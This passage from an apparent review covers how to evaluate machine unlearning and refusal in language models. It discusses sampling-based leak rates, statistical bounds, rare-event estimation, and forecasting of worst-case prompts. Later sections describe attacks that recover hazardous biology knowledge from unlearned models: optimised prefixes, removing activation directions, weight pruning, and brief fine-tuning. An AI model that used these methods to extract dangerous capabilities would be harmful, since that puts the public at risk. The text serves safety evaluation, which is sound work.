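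Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 samples per question on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. For TOFU, a separate language model judged whether each output implied the reference answer. They chose this over word overlap because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. For example, an output that gave the invented author Carmen Montenegro's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction scored 0.8 out of 1 for overlap.

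The table gives their TOFU results at temperature 1 and top-p 1, for a small Llama model made to forget a tenth of the authors. The last column shows the score minus that of the retrained model, which never saw the facts about those authors.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Difference from retrained at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0 |
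| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | +0.142 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | −0.473 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

NPO+ENT is NPO with an added term that makes the outputs less varied. BLUR-NPO is another variant of NPO, unrelated to the BLUR benchmark. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model during training, looks for leaked answers, and adds them to the forget set.

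The leaks are concentrated in some questions. If every question leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, eight samples would reveal 84% of the answers, but they actually reveal 47.6%. An average over questions can therefore make a model look safer than it is on the questions that leak most.

On WMDP's biology questions, the model treated with NPO scored 26% at every $k$ and every decoding setting. Picking one of the four letters at random each time would score 25% at $k=1$ but 90% at $k=8$. The flat score means the model got each question either always right or always wrong. Its score was low because it no longer worked on these questions. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when asked to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish.

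For RMU, the WMDP score rose with the number of samples, $k$, at the more random settings. In the multiple-choice version, varied guessing alone could cause such a rise. The free-form answers are better evidence because the model had no options to choose from, and they also revealed more as $k$ grew.

### The score of a model that never saw the facts

The retrained model's score on TOFU rises from 0.169 to 0.622 although it was never trained on the facts being tested. Some of the answers marked correct must be lucky guesses, since an invented author's language or genre has only a few plausible values. Others may be vague answers that the judge accepted. These averages can't separate the two causes, but both also raise the unlearned models' scores, so only the amount by which an unlearned model outscores the retrained one is evidence of retained knowledge.

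For NPO, that excess is 0.037 at $k=1$ and 0.123 at $k=128$, compared with 0.119 and 0.264 for the original model. By this measure, NPO leaves about a third of the original model's advantage over a model that never learned the content when users get one attempt, and nearly half when they get 128. The model has clearly failed to forget the content, but it retains much less than the score of 0.745 suggests.

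Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an "illusion" of forgetting. Their control doesn't support this for every method, because BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model at every reported $k$. Greedy decoding also looks less misleading when compared with the control. With greedy decoding, NPO revealed 19.0% of the answers and the retrained model 8.3%, so greedy decoding was already enough to detect retained knowledge. With sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 1, the average rates were 20.5% and 16.8%, a smaller gap, because the extra randomness gave the retrained model more chances to produce answers it hadn't learned.

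Greedy decoding does not reliably show which questions are at risk. NPO's greedy answers did not reveal the correct answer for 81% of the questions, but sampled answers to those questions revealed it 10.7% of the time on average. For the other 19%, where the greedy answer did reveal it, only 62.4% of samples did. The overall average was therefore nearly the same with either method.

A model can score below the retrained baseline and still retain some facts, because it may guess less often than the retrained model. One TOFU question asks what field the invented author Ji-Yeon Park writes about. The most revealing of the retrained model's 128 answers was psychology, which is wrong. BLUR-NPO gave the right answer, leadership, at least once in 128 attempts, despite its low average. It is therefore better to compare the two models question by question and give more weight to answers that are hard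 to guess. For example, another question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. At temperature 0.2, the retrained model's most revealing answer was Amos Golan, while NPO produced the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, which is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

The same caution applies to MUSE, where NPO's score rose from 0.23 to 0.94. In the examples Reisizadeh and colleagues print, the retrained model also produced the new number of a Polish bus route, the 100 gigabytes hackers stole from a weapons maker, and the 11,000 jobs Vodafone planned to cut.

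RULE's score of 0.041 is far below what a model that never saw the facts would get. This is an advantage if the goal is to keep content out of the outputs, and RULE achieved it without hurting answers about the other authors. But its training directly reduces the kind of leak the test measures, on the same questions, just as gradient ascent directly raises the forget loss. The low score is therefore good evidence about sampled answers to those questions, but only weak evidence that the facts are gone from the weights.

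### What an evaluator can conclude from no hits

An estimate from samples has a margin of error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) shows how to calculate upper limits that hold with a chosen confidence, whatever the model's output distribution. For a yes-or-no score, such as whether a response leaks the content, it uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, this bound is the leak rate at which an evaluator would have only a 5% chance of seeing so few leaks.

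If none of the $n$ samples leaks, the bound is easy to work out. A model with leak rate $p$ produces no leaks with probability $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 200 samples the limit is 1.5%. To bring it down to one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million samples without a leak.

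A model that leaks the content in 1.5% of samples has a leak@128, the chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts, of about 0.85. If a test of 200 samples finds no leaks, the estimate of leak@128 is exactly 0, even though the data can't rule out a true value of 0.85.

Pooling samples across questions gives a tight limit on the average leak rate but a much looser one on the rate for any single question. If 400 questions with 200 samples each produce no leaks, the 80,000 samples limit the average rate to about 0.004%, but one question could still leak 1.5% of the time if the others never did. A judge that misses leaks also raises the limit, which doubles if the judge catches only half of them.

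For graded scores, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that an output reveals more than some amount $x$. They take the observed share of such outputs and add a margin of

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 1,024 samples, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the limit can't go below 3.8% even if no output reveals anything. The yes-or-no bound would be 0.3% in that case. They also derive bounds on the average score and its standard deviation.

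One study sampled answers from a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, marked each answer as a leak or not, and calculated an upper limit on the leak rate for each question. Greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The model may leak less often than the limit, which depends on the number of samples as well as the number of leaks. The test also counted any answer containing the right keyword as a leak, and there was no model retrained without Harry Potter to show how often the keyword would appear by chance.

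These guarantees depend on the decoding settings and, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge, apply to one prompt at a time. The fix they propose, NPO+ENT, makes the outputs on forget questions so uniform that sampling mostly repeats the greedy answer. It reduced leakage in their own tests on a different small model, but in Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests it leaked slightly more than plain NPO.

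### Estimating rates too low to observe

When an event is much rarer than one in $n$, ordinary sampling almost always returns zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that such a result can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing outputs from a second model, called the proposal model, that produces the content much more often. The evaluator then corrects for the difference between the two models:

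$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $q$ is the proposal model, $p$ is the model under test, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds the content in output $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $q$ reveals a secret in half its outputs, and each of those outputs is 5,000 times less likely under $p$. Out of 500 samples from $q$, about 250 reveal the secret, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. With ordinary sampling from $p$, it would take about 10,000 outputs to get one leak on average.

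The weight is a likelihood ratio, the exponential of the difference between the two models' total losses on the same text. Likelihood is much more useful here than as a score on a reference answer, because the judge has already decided that the text reveals the content, whatever its wording. The evaluator needs the likelihood only to work out how often the tested model would write that text.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce everything the tested model can, but any single estimate can be far off. If the tested model usually leaks the content in French and the proposal model hardly ever writes French, most runs will miss those leaks and give too low a figure. Long outputs also make the weights unstable, because a difference of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000.

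In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models answer harmful requests. They studied refusals rather than unlearning, but the question of how much a few samples can miss is the same. They first sent 313 requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse them.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
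|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A second language model decided which answers were harmful, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests for which every answer was safe would be counted as having at least one harmful answer. The results for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that its error rate on their answers was lower than that, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain.

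Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The comparison excludes requests that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest events. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on a model available to them only through a company's interface.

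Rewording a request greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more persuasive. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the paraphrase that produced the highest estimate. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what users will see.

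Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate even smaller probabilities, but of a different event. They always use greedy decoding and estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. These probabilities are between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in models with one to four layers. The reference values come from Wu and Hilton, who ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of input.

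Parulekar and Liu use multilevel splitting instead of importance sampling. The method starts with a set of internal activations and keeps the 40% or so that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies and slightly changes those it kept until the set is back to its original size, and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The final estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, and each round involves only a fairly common event.

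This method needs activations from just 65,536 inputs, about 65,000 times fewer than the reference values, though each estimate also takes several minutes of further computation. The estimates have large errors, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. Repeated runs on the same token agreed closely, so an evaluator can't detect these errors by running the method again. The method may also consider some activations that no input can produce.

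The two papers disagree about how well importance sampling works when it searches for unusual inputs. Wu and Hilton found that it did better than methods based on activations, but they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have. Parulekar and Liu left out this adjustment, and importance sampling then often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They also fixed a bug in the strongest of the older activation methods. That method tends to overestimate, which is usually the less dangerous mistake for a safety claim, and it did better than their own method when they penalised underestimates heavily.

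### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer can test only a small share of the prompts that users will eventually send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate how bad the worst untested prompt will be. For each tested prompt, they measure the probability that it brings out the unwanted content. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

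$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-c}$$

and fits the constants $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest values. Every tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies the logarithm by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 10 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 100 above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 0.002 for one prompt in 1,000, 0.017 for one in 10,000 and 0.065 for one in 100,000. A test of 100 prompts that saw no leaks at all could thus predict a noticeable risk at a larger scale.

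Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large.

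Most of these tests didn't measure how often the model gave useful instructions. To save computation, Jones and colleagues used the likelihood of one fixed sentence, and they note that the same instructions in a different word order wouldn't count. Their forecasts mostly show that this likelihood grows predictably, not that the total over all wordings does. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and looked for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues used importance-sampling estimates from 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and these predictions also matched well.

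A leak can be likely across many prompts even if it is unlikely on any one of them. If 100,000 users each send a prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of a leak, there is a 63% chance that at least one user gets the content. For forgotten facts, a developer would have to make the same forecast for a retrained model, because the best of its guesses also gets closer to the facts as the number of prompts grows.

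All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. The assumption fails when a user changes the prompt after each refusal or optimises a prompt against a copy of the model.

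## What prompts, probes and fine-tuning recover

Sampling measures how often a model produces the removed content in reply to ordinary prompts. People who want that content will try harder, so evaluators do too. They reword the question, or use automated search to find text that makes the model more likely to answer it. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the answer from the model's internal activations, which tests whether the model still computes an answer it doesn't write. Or they fine-tune the model briefly and test it again.

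### The same models under different attacks

The best-known result comes from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They started from Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and attacked three altered versions of it: the public RMU model, one treated with NPO, and one trained with DPO to refuse such questions. The DPO model was a comparison, since refusal training isn't meant to erase knowledge. The table gives accuracy on these questions.

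| What the researchers did | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the questions normally | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Read answers from the activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Added an optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleted a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removed one direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on five forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
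| Fine-tuned on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning on five samples raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost its original level. Feng and colleagues say these samples came from the retain set, but in Łucki and colleagues' own table the figure is for the forget set. The difference matters because forget-set texts could teach the model some of the material being tested. The run with ten retain-set samples largely removes that worry. Those texts cover ordinary biology, and the model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly after training on them, but ten texts can't have contained the answers to 400 questions about hazardous biology.

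NPO resisted most of the attacks better than RMU, but it also did more damage to the model, lowering its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%. Łucki and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly obscure knowledge, much as refusal training does. Their figures come from the probabilities of the four answer letters. In Feng and colleagues' tests, those probabilities showed more recovery than the full text of the answers did. The 62.4% figure is therefore strong evidence that the model can pick the right option again, but weaker evidence that it could explain the answer.

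### Answer probabilities and written answers

If unlearning had only taught a model to refuse or ramble, its accuracy should be much higher when measured from the probabilities of the answer letters than from its written answers. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, compared the two for eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They also reworded the questions, for instance as a conversation or a poem, and put irrelevant text in front of them. They found that the two accuracies were highly correlated and concluded that refusals and odd formatting were generally not hiding answers.

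Part of this agreement is automatic because Jang and colleagues looked only at the next token the model produced. With greedy decoding, if that token is one of the four letters, it is also the most likely of the four, so both methods record the same answer. The methods can differ only when the model writes something else, in which case they scored the written answer at 25%, the same as guessing.

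The RMU model wrote a letter on only 40% of questions and was right on about 40% of those. Counting its other answers as random guesses, its written score was about 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. The letter probabilities gave a similar total, so they can't have been much better than guessing on the other 60% of questions. There was therefore little sign that the model knew the answers to the questions where its output was badly formatted.

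This gives likelihood scores some support. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, an evaluator who reads the probabilities of the four letters will usually reach the same verdict as one who reads the model's answers. Jang and colleagues didn't measure the loss on a long reference answer, so the support doesn't extend to that score. The support is also weaker when the model is under attack. In Feng and colleagues' test, an optimised prefix greatly raised accuracy as scored by letter but hardly helped the model write correct answers.

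The two measures can also agree while missing the same knowledge. One kind of irrelevant text raised the accuracy of a model treated with ELM, another unlearning method, from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the untreated model. No rewording had a similar effect on RMU, but Łucki and colleagues had already restored nearly all of an RMU model's accuracy with ten ordinary biology texts, though Jang and colleagues call the method's removal of knowledge robust.

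### What the activations reveal

Łucki and colleagues read answers from the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations to get the answer the model would give at that point. No layer of the RMU model scored above 31.8%, but the model scored 64.7% when they removed one direction from the activations at each layer, without changing its weights.

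The two results are compatible because a probe can detect only what the model has computed for a given input. RMU scrambles the activations at an early layer, so the later layers may never retrieve the answer, and a probe would then find nothing even if the fact were still in the weights. Łucki and colleagues chose the directions by comparing the RMU model with the original, so the original could in principle have supplied information. Accuracy still reached 54.6% when they did not use the original model.

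A successful probe can mislead too. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget a whole class of pictures. They then replaced the final layer and trained only the new one, using labelled pictures of all classes, including the forgotten one. Before this step, the four unlearned models in the table recognised at most 0.2% of the forgotten class. The table shows their accuracy on that class afterwards.

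| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent with a retain term) | 67.1% | 67.2% |

The fair comparison for an unlearned model is a retrained model that never saw the class. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model still reached 77.4%, because features learned from other pictures also describe the new ones well, and the new layer learns the label from the examples. The model trained on random labels reached 92.5%, keeping 15 of the 17 percentage points that separate the original from the retrained model, so most of what the original had learned about the class was still there. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model beat every unlearned model and even the original, so the probe gives no evidence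 of leftover knowledge.

In a second experiment, which used no probe, Gao and colleagues applied the unlearning methods only to the final layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on a single forgotten class still fell to almost zero. A classifier can therefore pass the usual test of forgetting even though all its features stay the same.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned classifiers with ten models retrained from different random seeds, to allow for the natural variation among retrained models. On CIFAR-10, all seven unlearning methods produced models whose internal features differed from those of the retrained models by more than that variation, although most of the methods had brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. They stress that the test works in only one direction, because features within the normal range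 would not prove that a model had forgotten.

Unusual features don't prove that knowledge remains, either. The Amnesiac method produced features very unlike those of the retrained models, but in all three runs Yong and colleagues failed to restore the forgotten class by fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning as a limit on what prompts can recover

Nobody can try every prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest also testing a model by changing its weights. They borrow the idea from engineers, who test a bridge or building with heavier loads than it will have to carry. If changing the weights doesn't bring out a capability, prompts alone are unlikely to.

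The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods and saved versions at several stages. Including one public model, they had 65 models to test. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five using prompts and six changing the weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and for the best version from six of the methods. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers.

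| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

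On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. To make the test harder, the UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

Fine-tuning is therefore a good practical guide to the most that prompts can recover, but not a proven upper limit. A short run on one set of texts tries only a few of the possible changes to a model, and a clever prompt may recover something it misses, as in the five exceptions. All the models also came from a single original. Fine-tuning can also greatly overestimate what prompts recover. For representation rerouting, which trains a model to divert its activations on hazardous text, the best prompt attack reached 28% and the best fine-tuning attack 66%. Untried prompts could reach anywhere between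 the two.

Each fine-tuning run used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. That was enough to restore more than 30 percentage points for every method that had kept the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single update restored more than 25 points.

A very large rise in loss doesn't prevent a capability from being recovered. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and found that its perplexity on hazardous text rose roughly ten-thousandfold, which is a rise in loss of about 9.2 nats per token. The rise was confined to the target subject and related text, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed the same. But Che and colleagues' RMU model, made from a close relative of the same Llama model, was among those that regained more than 30 points.

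### How an attack can teach

Feng and colleagues object that such attacks may supply the knowledge they seem to recover. Their first argument concerns the optimised prefix in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, which was about 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a prefix of that length can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so the right answers to 55% of some 1,300 questions take 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. The prefix could therefore contain all the answers it appeared to recover.

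It would need even less room than that, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right. The smallest number of bits per question that allows an accuracy of $a$ is

$$R(a)=2-h(a)-(1-a)\log_2 3$$

where $h(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. For an accuracy of 55% this is 0.29 bits, or about 380 bits for the whole test.

The calculation shows only that the prefix could have held the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on just six questions. Answers to the others would have had to come from the original model, whose activations the search tried to match, but the search used that model only on the same six questions. It seems more likely that the prefix disabled RMU's interference.

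In a second test, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted to the questions, then used seven of them to optimise a prefix on that copy. Adding the prefix to the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which had never gone through unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They see this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge.

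The ordinary model had already learned some of the answers, so the prefix may instead have helped it produce them. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack also raised their original model, which had not undergone unlearning, from 70% to 75%. Optimising a prefix on a copy that had not been exposed to the test would help to distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the prefix raised the score by 14 points in a model with nothing to restore, so a similar rise in an unlearned model doesn't by itself prove that unlearning failed.

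In the third experiment, Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest clearly improved. Phi-1.5 had no memorized facts about these authors to recover, so the questions must share patterns that make right answers easier to spot. An evaluator who fine-tuned an unlearned model on some authors and saw it improve on others could easily mistake this effect for recovered memory.

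If fine-tuning teaches the model a little instead of only recovering what it already knew, a researcher can wrongly conclude that an unlearning method has failed. This is less of a problem for a developer who uses fine-tuning to estimate the worst that could happen, because the error overstates the risk.

### Running the attack on a model that never knew

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids most of these problems. They split the facts that unlearning was meant to remove into two groups that give no information about each other, such as the years of unrelated events, then fine-tuned the model on one group and tested it on the other. If unlearning only suppressed the facts, fine-tuning on the first group should also bring back the second, but it can't bring back facts that are gone.

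Their definition of removal is strict. For a question with answer $Y$ and unlearned weights $U(\theta)$, the mutual information must be zero:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

After a model successfully unlearns that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights do not differ in any predictable way from what they would be if the date had been 1949. This definition of successful unlearning is meant only for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

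Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. On facts learned in original training, the unlearned model had at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after both received the same fine-tuning. This ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 64% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all the facts would still score about 25%, a ratio of 39%. Even allowing for guesses, a ratio of 88% means the methods can have removed little of the knowledge.

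They checked the procedure with invented birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after practice on some of them, so the practice taught it very little about the rest. The same procedure raised accuracy from 35% to 83% in a model they had trained to conceal birthdays it still stored. The large difference between these results makes the test convincing. The Phi-1.5 experiment had no such check, and its questions turned out not to be independent.

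Some unlearning methods succeeded on the birthdays. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what a model that never knew the birthdays would achieve. The model had learned them in a separate fine-tuning run, so Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts learned this way may make unlearning look more robust than it is for ordinary knowledge.

Yong and colleagues used their retrained image classifiers as a similar control. They fine-tuned each model on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes through the data until it recognised 90% of new ones. Seven of the ten retrained models reached this level, after 44 to 48 passes. Models treated with the SSD method needed only 25 to 35, so they had probably kept some knowledge of the class. SCRUB needed just 4 or 5, but its accuracy on all other classes was then zero. A model that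 gave every picture the same label would produce that result, so the fast recovery is little evidence that the model retained knowledge of the class.

Comparison with a retrained model can reverse a conclusion, because without it any return of a forgotten class could be mistaken for a failure to forget. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators that had unlearned one class. Twenty examples of that class brought it back less strongly in the unlearned models than in a retrained one when the images were handwritten digits, but more strongly when they were faces. Each figure comes from a single run.

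Such tests can also reveal differences between models that accuracy and loss did not show beforehand. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods at points where their accuracy on the forgotten facts is nearly identical and their loss on Wikipedia text is similar. After Deeb and Roger's procedure, accuracy was consistently lower for one method than for the other on both datasets tested.

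For large language models, evaluators usually have no version that never had the knowledge. They can still choose fine-tuning texts unrelated to the test, run the same attack on the original model, and check whether the model can write the answers as well as select them. Feng and colleagues also recommend limiting how much information an attack may supply and reporting results in several answer formats.

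### When an attack fails

Attacks on RMU show how little one failed attack can prove. Li and colleagues reported that a standard method for optimising prompts did not work against RMU, but Łucki and colleagues adapted the method to the way RMU works and reached 53.9% on the same public model. Similarly, RepNoise is intended to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, but Deeb and Roger tried many fine-tuning settings and eventually matched the original model's accuracy.

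A model may also resist fine-tuning because it is broken. TAR was the only method in Che and colleagues' study that resisted fine-tuning, with a score of 36% after the strongest attack, but the TAR model scored 0.12 for written answers and often had trouble producing fluent text. Resistance is evidence of selective removal only if the model still works on other subjects.

Deeb and Roger's test can also miss facts that are still in the weights. If each fact were hidden in a different place, training on some facts might not reveal the others. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

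An attack's failure is most informative when the attack is known to work on other models. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports such a failure against JensUn, the method on which Peleg and colleagues' JensUn++ builds. With 200 steps of fine-tuning on two of five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics, and with 1,000 steps it answered 9. In the same set of experiments, a model treated with a version of NPO designed to resist such attacks went back up to 58% after relearning. The comparison makes it less likely that JensUn survived only because the attack was weak, although the relearning data may have differed. To tell how many of the nine correct answers were guesses, one would need to test a model that never knew the facts.

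## Filtered and localised training data: loss, task scores and the cost of recovery

Keeping knowledge out of the training data gives developers better reason to expect ignorance than trying to remove it afterwards, because the model never saw most of the relevant text. But filters miss documents, and a model can infer some facts from related material, so someone still has to measure what it knows. Much of this evidence consists of losses, which are stronger evidence here than after unlearning because the developer can sometimes train a second model on the unfiltered data and compare their losses on the same text.

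### Biology kept out of a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues used loss on biology articles as a proxy because the model they trained on English Wikipedia, with 254 million parameters, was too small to get meaningful scores on a test like WMDP. They acknowledge that this loss may not reflect how a model would do on real tasks.

One experiment compared a model trained on all the data with three models trained to keep biology out. For the first, a weak filter removed the articles classed as biology, which make up 3.7% of the tokens. For the second, a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The third used selective gradient masking, which set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. These were then deleted at the end of training. The third model had the highest loss on biology, followed by the strict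 filter and then the weak one.

A difference in nats is hard to interpret, because bringing a loss down from 10 to 9 takes far less training than bringing it down from 3 to 2. The researchers therefore translated losses into computing power. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted the curve

$$\ell=\alpha\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute used in training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. For any loss, the curve gives the compute at which an unfiltered model would reach it. The table shows how much less compute that is than the full unfiltered run used. A negative number means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

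| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

After gradient masking, the model predicts biology articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute. That figure is an extrapolation, since even the smallest model used to fit the curve had about 1.8% of the compute of the largest. An unfiltered model with so little training is also bad at English in general, while the masked model writes much better English. So if the two have the same loss on biology articles, the masked one probably knows even less biology.

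These losses already include the bias correction for words that have become unlikely everywhere. Shilov and colleagues also examined individual tokens and found that many biology tokens had become moderately harder to predict. They found no long tail of extreme losses, which would have suggested that words were being blocked.

Much of the rise was there before any parameters were deleted. With the settings in the table, the complete model, including its biology parameters, was already only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. It had never learned much biology in the small part of the network reserved for it. With looser masking and more neurons set aside, the deficit was 30% before deletion and 88% after, so most of the rise in that version came from deleting parameters.

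A loss can also be converted into an equivalent amount of training data. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it. The model was trained on these 144 million tokens without any masking, but its final loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. The researchers did not apply the bias correction here, so the model may have learned more Spanish than the 0.7% suggests.

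### What a recovery curve adds

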